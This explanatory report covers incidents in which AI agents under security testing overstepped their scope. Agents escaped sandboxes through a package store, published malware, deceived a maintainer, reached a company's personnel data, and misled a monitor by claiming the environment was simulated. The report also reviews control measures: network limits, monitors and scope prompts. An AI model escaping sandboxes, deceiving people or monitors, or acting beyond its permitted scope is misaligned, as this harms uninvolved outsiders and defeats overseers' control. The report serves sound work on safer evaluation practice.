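Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages inside Anthropic. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's software directly. The agents got in through flaws in business software from other suppliers. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details of customers and partners, but not to users' conversations, source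 code or model weights.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Neither account is settled (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to Anthropic's statement, its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

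Anthropic's May 2026 bounty terms let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove that it exists. Researchers must avoid reading data, may not keep any, and must report whatever they see by accident. Opening one salary record might be enough to prove a flaw, but browsing through many would go too far. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened without Cathedral's full logs. An agent makes this limit harder to respect because it may read hundreds of files before anyone looks at what it has found.

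Anthropic also probably could not give permission for all the software involved. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that another company owns, operates or controls, even if they appear under Anthropic's web domain. Anthropic has used the same exclusion on HackerOne, the platform that hosts its bounty. The 2026 bounty terms offer a discretionary $100 for flaws that other companies fix with Anthropic's coordination, so Anthropic expected some reports about suppliers' software. But accepting a report does not authorise an attack on the supplier, and Anthropic's promise not to sue researchers cannot stop the supplier from suing them.

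Whether Cathedral crossed that line depends on whether the exclusion still applied in October and whose machines the software ran on. The suppliers' names are not public. Even if every company gave valid permission, the employees whose salaries were within reach had not agreed to the test.

Cathedral found a real weakness. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Washington Post. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, reports that he called the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs. Finding such weaknesses is a good argument for bounties, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules of this one.

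Two of Anthropic's terms are relevant to agent tests in general. Researchers must add their HackerOne name to the requests they send, so the company can tell them from criminals. None of the test agents in July carried such a label. Anthropic alone also decides whether a researcher acted in good faith and deserves legal protection, which is less helpful because a researcher who embarrasses the company has reason to want a neutral judge.

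### Controls adopted since July

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have changed how they run tests. Most of the changes restrict what agents can reach or help testers notice sooner when agents misbehave.

| Control | What it is meant to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | Accidental connections, as in Irregular's tests | Escapes through unknown flaws, as at OpenAI |
| List of permitted destinations | Contact with other services, such as email providers | Misuse of a permitted service |
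| Monitoring during the run | Long attacks that nobody notices | Harm before anyone reacts |
| Stated scope | Attacks based on assumed permission | Agents that knowingly overstep |
| Check that the task is solvable | Agents looking elsewhere because the task is impossible | Overstepping on tasks that are merely hard |

AISI staff must now justify giving agents internet access in its cyber ranges, where access used to be the default. AISI is also adding fine-grained network controls. It does not say in its incident report who judges the justification or whether that person must consider the risk to outsiders. These gaps matter because a tester who wants a realistic result can always find a reason for access.

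Anthropic's default for cyber evaluations, set on 31 August, is stricter. The agent's environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. When considering exceptions for outside testers of its unreleased models, Anthropic asks whether it could reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope. This is a better test than realism alone because access then depends on whether someone can intervene.

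The safety of a list of permitted destinations depends on what an agent can do at each one. Many testers would want GitHub on the list because it hosts useful tools, but AISI's agent used it to submit malware and argue with Demir. Allowing downloads while blocking uploads would have stopped the pull request, but this requires a filter that inspects the traffic, since one that checks only the destination can't tell a download from a pull request. A permitted service may also have flaws. The agents at OpenAI, for example, got out through the package store they used to install software.

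Anthropic wants testers to try to break their sandboxes before using them. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then attempts an escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This could reveal a flaw before hundreds of runs depend on the sandbox, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that a later one will fail. Anthropic's review of its own recent evaluations found no escapes, although models had exploited several mistakes in the sandboxes' settings.

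#### Watching the run

AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic already has a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes better alerts and monitoring of models' reasoning, tighter network protections and a central process for handling incidents.

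OpenAI tried its existing review system on records from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to CyberScoop. But flags only help if someone acts on them, and OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alert. Anthropic's approach of ending the run automatically avoids this weakness but spoils some legitimate runs.

Several safeguards are much stronger than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a sandbox is open by mistake in one run in 1,000, and a monitor misses one attack in ten. If the two failures are independent, an attack can get past both in at most one run in 10,000. They would not be independent with the monitor that would have missed the PyPI run, because the model's claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. A rule that stops any unexpected connection, regardless of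 the model's reasoning, would avoid this problem.

Jha and colleagues tested an even simpler control, ending a run after a set number of steps. They tried this because runs with risky behaviour were longer than other runs in their experiments with simulated faults. In a preliminary analysis, the limit prevented harm only when it also made the agents much less useful. A step limit would work especially poorly for hacking tests, since testers often want to know what a model can do in a long run.

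#### Scope and solvable tasks

Anthropic now requires every prompt to list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. It also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the statement about access is false.

Stating the scope in the prompt can prevent honest confusion, but it would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because most of the agents knew that the attack was out of scope. Testers should therefore not rely on a prompt to keep outsiders safe.

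AISI and Anthropic have both added checks that tasks are solvable, since blocked tasks preceded many of the incidents. A task that passes the check before a run can still become unsolvable if its target shuts down midway, as the research model's did. Letting the model give up would cover such failures. Testers also need some very hard tasks to find the limits of a model's ability, so they can't remove every incentive to look for workarounds.

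### Terms for contractors

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* calls the commitment a requirement, and Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests with the practices in place. Written terms could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that reportedly contributed to the Irregular incidents.

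The published practices cover what a tester must do before and during a run, but not who tells a victim afterwards or who pays. A contract could settle both, and could also require the contractor to tell all its clients as soon as one finds a fault. That would have helped when several developers used the same firm. In August, Anthropic was still preparing separate rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without classifiers outside evaluations.

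When a developer sets the terms for a tester that is meant to be independent, it can refuse access if the tester rejects them, and it could use safety as a pretext for avoiding an unwelcome examination. ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, apparently the first time it had left the institute out, though it is unclear whether the July incident was the reason. Common terms written by someone other than the developer would protect outsiders without giving the developer this power.

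### How much realism is worth

The best argument for live internet access is that a model may look safer in a closed test environment than it really is. If a developer then releases the model with weak safeguards, many more strangers will be at risk than in any test. The public also learned early from the AISI incident that agents could deceive real people without being told to.

This argument is strongest for abilities that depend on the internet and weaker for finding flaws in a program or moving through a network, which a cyber range can reproduce with real software. Live access can also distort the result. Agents in AISI's test found accounts and instructions left by earlier runs, so success in a later run would have been weaker evidence of what one agent could do alone. Benchmark solutions may also be online.

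A model may act differently in a closed range once it recognises that the environment is fake. In Anthropic's recreated hacking task, its newest models did harmful things only after correctly stating that the environment was not real. A closed test could therefore exaggerate how readily they would harm people, though it would still show what they were able to do.

A tester can reduce the conflict by using live access sparingly. At the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5, the model would overstep in about nine of 43 live runs, compared with two or three of 12. But if the model solves about half its attempts, the 95 percent margin of error grows from roughly 15 percentage points with 43 runs to 28 points with 12. Twelve runs are enough to detect a large difference from the closed version, but not a small one.

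Fewer runs also cost less to supervise. At the $60 an hour used earlier, supervising twelve ten-hour runs would cost $7,200, compared with $25,800 for 43. A tester could carry out most runs in a closed range, identify where agents failed because they lacked internet access, and open the connection only for those parts.

Harm to outsiders deserves more weight than it would get in a simple comparison of harms and benefits, because a tester that saves money by using the real internet is using strangers' time and systems instead of its own. Live access is justified only if the test addresses an important question that a simulation can't answer, and the tester can stop the agent before it reaches anyone who hasn't consented.

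### Simulated services and volunteer targets

Testers have several alternatives to both a sealed network and the open internet. In the joint exercise by national testing bodies, Seah and colleagues replaced the websites in some tasks with imitation tools. Having a language model generate a tool's responses during the test is flexible, but the same action may then produce different results in different runs. The testers wrote the responses in code instead so that they could compare agents fairly.

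Jha and colleagues let agents reach more of the real internet. They copied ten researchers' homepages into the test environment and redirected agents to the copies. Agents could still reach sites such as GitHub, so one whose download failed could search widely.

Simulating the obvious routes to outsiders was not enough, because the open part still caused trouble. In a trial before the main study, an agent failed to find a file on a researcher's site and read through the researcher's public code. One file contained a safety benchmark with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the file set off an investigation that eventually involved university administrators and campus security. The team removed the site from the study and tightened its set-up.

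A private copy of PyPI would be a good compromise for tests like the one in which Mythos 5 published malware. The agent could install real packages and publish its own, and a simulated employee could install the packages it published. No outside scanner would find those packages. The copy would need regular updates, and the tester would have to secure it better than OpenAI secured its package store.

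People are harder to imitate than registries. Language models can play maintainers, but a test of deception then measures how well one model fools another. Volunteers would be more realistic. A programmer could agree to receive a fraudulent pull request at some point in the next six months, on a project created for the purpose, and be paid for the time. This complies with the kernel project's rule, and keeping the date secret preserves some surprise. Volunteers may still be more suspicious than usual because they expect an attack, so a low success rate would not prove that a model is harmless.

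Organisations can also volunteer, as projects do when they enrol in OSS Scanner. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering models and on-site engineers to the people who defend power grids and water systems. Both programmes show that organisations can take part in AI security work by agreement, though neither tests dangerous abilities. Anthropic lets its own researchers look for flaws in closed-source software only when it has authorisation to examine that software. Its test agents should have to meet the same standard.

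### Shared standards

No common standard for live testing appears to exist yet. Seah and colleagues come closest to mentioning outsiders when they explain that synthetic tools helped avoid "unanticipated real-world impact". Using them was a design choice for one part of an exercise on testing methods, and it does not commit any member of the network to a rule.

The guidance NIST, NSA and CISA published in October concerns incidents during training. It defines a control incident by the operator's own rules, not by harm to third parties. METR isn't known to have issued rules on whom a test may affect.

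The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published guidance on third-party assessments in 2025. "Third party" here means the outside assessor, not a stranger whom the assessment might harm. Anthropic uses the term the same way in its practices. A standard could therefore discuss third parties at length without including any protection for maintainers.

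Irregular's promised white paper may fill part of the gap, but a contractor and its customers are poorly placed to decide alone what outsiders should tolerate. Maintainers, code hosts and package registries should help write the standard, much as Zurich's ethics committee promised to involve online communities. They could say which simulated services would be realistic enough and how testers should identify themselves. They could also provide an emergency contact reachable at weekends, when much of the activity in both the AISI and Hugging Face cases took place.
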